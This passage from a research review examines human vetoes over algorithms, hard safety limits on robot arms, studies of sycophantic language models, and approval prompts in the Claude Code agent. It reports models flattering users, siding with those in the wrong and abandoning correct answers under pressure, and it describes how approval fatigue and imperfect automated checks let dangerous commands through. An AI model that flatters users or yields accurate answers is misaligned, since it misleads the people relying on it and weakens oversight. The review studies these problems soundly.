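If people can always reject the system's choice, they will sometimes reject a good one. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. The paper also has a mathematical model in which workers overrule an algorithm more accurate than they are to look skilled. That motive is probably weaker for people alone at home with a robot arm, so they may use a veto better than judges do.

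A veto can still improve results overall if enough people would otherwise refuse the system. In an invented example, the arm picks the better bottle 90% of the time, and a person working alone does so 70% of the time. Without a veto, 40% of people use the arm, so the overall success rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%. With a veto, 80% use it, and although their bad vetoes lower its success rate to 85%, the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%.

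However, if 70% of people would have used the arm without a veto, the result without one would have been 84%, and adding a veto would make it worse. Whether a veto improves performance therefore depends on how many people would refuse an arm without one, which none of these robot studies measured.

People can also use a veto well. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants made better predictions than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. They seem to have found some of its mistakes, which they couldn't have corrected if the model's predictions had always been final.

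### Limits that the user cannot change

A hard safety limit is most justified when the person's choice could seriously harm others and the system has reliable information that the person lacks. In Li and Zhang's rescue, for example, there is a gas leak, and obeying a mistaken instruction could kill everyone at the site. A person who might spill their own drink has a much better claim to take the risk.

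Limits also differ in how much they restrict the person. Gopinath and colleagues capped their arm's speed at 20 centimetres per second along each axis, whatever level of help the user chose. The arm can apply such a cap without evaluating anyone's choice. A weight limit is more restrictive because the arm would not lift the left-hand bottle, but it prevents an accident without making the person take the right-hand one.

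No experiment described here compared trust in the same system with and without a hard limit, so the limit's effect on trust has to be inferred. People who read about a robot that refused to block an emergency exit trusted it more than one that obeyed, which suggests that a limit need not reduce trust if people can see the danger. The forecasters were as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones. This suggests that people can accept some restrictions on their control, though nobody's safety was at stake in the forecasting.

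A limit that often stops harmless actions could lead people to use the system less. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse. A robotic arm that wrongly fails to lift a bottle is worse in one respect, because the person cannot ignore the error and carry on.

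## Do the findings hold for assistants that advise in words?

The findings hold in part. People tend to trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, much as they gave the deferring robot arm the highest trust ratings. But the effect of agreement is modest and has exceptions. People also often want to check the work of an assistant they trust. None of the studies below tested an assistant that states its disagreement and then does what the person asked.

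Someone who asks a decision aid or a chatbot for advice usually carries out the choice themselves, so the assistant can't override them the way a robot arm can. It can argue or refuse to help, and the person can ignore it. Software agents are closer to robots because they run commands and change files.

### Doing as asked and agreeing

Suppose someone wants help writing an angry letter to their landlord about broken heating, and the assistant rates a polite letter as more likely to get it fixed. It could write the angry letter and add that a polite one would probably work better. The assistant would be deferring to the person's choice, and the person would know that it would have chosen differently.

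An assistant that advises in words could also tell someone that an angry letter is a good idea. Researchers call this sycophancy, which covers agreeing with people, flattering them or validating what they did when an honest assessment would be less favourable. A robot arm that fetches the left bottle doesn't indicate which bottle is better. It would be sycophantic only if it had a display that rated the left bottle higher when its software had scored the right one higher.

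The difference matters for trust because someone who hears a concern and goes ahead anyway can compare the warning with the result, but someone who hears only agreement has no reason to suspect that the assistant's own rating was different.

### How people rate a model that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each talked to a language model about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. On a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the agreeing version 0.43 points higher for ability and reliability, and 0.45 points higher for integrity. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001 for each).

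These differences are modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the agreeing group would trust their model more about 58% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the confidence intervals. Agreement had a larger effect on how people saw the quarrel. The agreeing group's belief that they had been in the right was 1.03 points higher on a seven-point scale.

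The experiment had no neutral model, so part of the gap may reflect how people react to a model that condemns them. It also didn't establish who was right in these quarrels, so the agreeing model was not necessarily endorsing a worse view. To address that problem, a second experiment asked 804 people to imagine themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute. Those who read a reply taking their side still trusted the model more, by 0.47 points for ability and 0.61 for integrity.

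Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and added an experiment in which they told 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the source less when told it was an AI. But agreement raised their trust in both sources, and it swayed their judgement about as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include an ordinary model. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, another put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one (p < 0.001).

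The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. In benchmark tests, the ordinary model already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, so making it more agreeable may have made little difference. The instructions also changed the model's manner, and people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied only how a model responded to people's views and kept the instructions on tone the same. Five hundred people talked to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who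 picked the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

The same researchers ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an assigned model every other day. The gap between people's willingness to ask the AI for personal advice and their willingness to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (p = 0.034). Few studies measure repeated use, but people in this one had to keep talking to the model they were given, so it doesn't show whether they would have abandoned a challenging one.

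Agreeing with users can also reduce their trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a model that shifted its position towards the user's gained trust if its manner was neutral, but lost trust if it also complimented the user, which people found less authentic. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model agreed with false claims relied on it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell during the task. This result may differ from Cheng's because factual errors are usually easier to catch than a one-sided reading of a quarrel.

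### Is trust gained by agreement warranted?

An assistant's agreement is useful evidence only if the assistant would probably have disagreed with someone who was wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Suppose that half of all writers are in the right, and that a model sides with 90% of them (an invented figure) and with 51% of those in the wrong. Its support raises the chance that a writer is in the right from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 64%. If it sided with only 10% of those in the wrong, its support would raise the chance to 90%. Someone who mistakes the first kind of model for the second will be far too sure that they are right. This mistake seems common, since Cheng's participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as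 often as the non-sycophantic one.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule. Those who received unbiased examples found it nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, probably because examples chosen to fit a person's current guess make the guess look better without testing it.

Whether the trust is misplaced also depends on what the person wants. Lee and See tied trust to the person's goals, and someone who wants to feel understood may be right to trust a sycophantic model for that. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 391 people rated either a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic one scored about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. But Cheng's trust scale included truthfulness and integrity, and a model that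 agrees with everyone has given no evidence of either.

Naveed and Fain's participants gave higher trust ratings to the model that was less accurate under pressure. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. Participants never saw this difference, because they were discussing matters of opinion. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the version of the model made no significant difference to the quality of the final emails. People may have had little chance to see the less agreeable model's benefits.

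### Wanting to check a trusted system

People who trust an assistant may still not want to hand the work over to it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, studied 56 people at an Italian university, most of them in computer science. Each person watched seven videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw what they took to be an AI's answer, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said how they would use it on a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use the system but verify its output 58.7% of the time, to reject its help 29.1% and to delegate fully 12.2%.

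People rated their trust at 3 or 4 in 217 trials, but kept control in 79.3% of them. They usually did so by verifying, though in 26 trials they rejected the system's help. Even at the highest rating, they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials.

Still, when someone's trust was a point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. At low trust ratings, people mostly rejected the system or chose to verify its output. A large share stopped wanting to check only at the highest rating.

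Keeping control in this way is mostly not disuse, since checking a useful answer is sensible if mistakes matter. The 26 rejections are closer to disuse. But participants were only stating an intention and didn't have to do the checking, so with real work to finish they might verify less often than they said. They also became more willing to delegate from one task to the next (p = 0.03), although their trust showed no similar trend. The researchers can't say whether this came from learning, growing comfort or tiredness.

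### Agents that ask for approval

Software agents provide evidence of what people do in practice. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code. By default, it originally asked the user for permission before each action. Users can turn these requests off or interrupt the agent while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

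Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions could arise because an agent that doesn't wait for approval gets further before anyone can object. People who disliked the agent's independence may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

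People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops give people a say before the agent commits to an option they would reject. The company used its own model to classify the reasons for interruptions and stops, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying sessions.

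Asking too often causes a different problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. Most commands are safe, so the 97% is not alarming in itself, but the contrast suggests that people exercise their judgement more when they can see the whole approach than when they see one step.

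To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

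The testers' own projects were not at risk, and Anthropic published the results while making the automated check the default for most individual and team users, so independent researchers should repeat the test. But low stakes alone would not explain why people caught fewer commands as sessions went on. A system that asks permission for everything appears to defer completely, yet it can lead to misuse because people approve actions they have stopped reading.

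### Which robot findings have a counterpart?

People highly trusted the arm that deferred to them, and they also rate models that agree with them highly, although the arm only carried out their choices while the models endorsed their views. In both settings, people's trust also differs from their reliance. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but still interrupt it, which fits the finding that people accept forecasts more readily when they can modify them. This parallel is loose because Anthropic did not compare Claude Code with an agent that users couldn't interrupt.

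Guidance has had no comparable test in assistants that advise in words. Researchers could compare an assistant that objects for as long as the person seems open to persuasion and then complies with one that agrees immediately and one that refuses. They could also check whether people learn to insist, as many did with the robot that gave way over the table. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary models often give up correct answers under pressure, but they used simulated users, so their test can't show what people learn when a model gives way.

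None of these studies measured trust after an agent replaced its user's choice with one it rated higher. Nor did they measure whom people blame when an assistant states a concern but does as they asked, and the plan then fails. The evidence on disuse is also limited. People said they would return to a model that agreed with them, but the researchers did not observe whether they stopped using one that disagreed.
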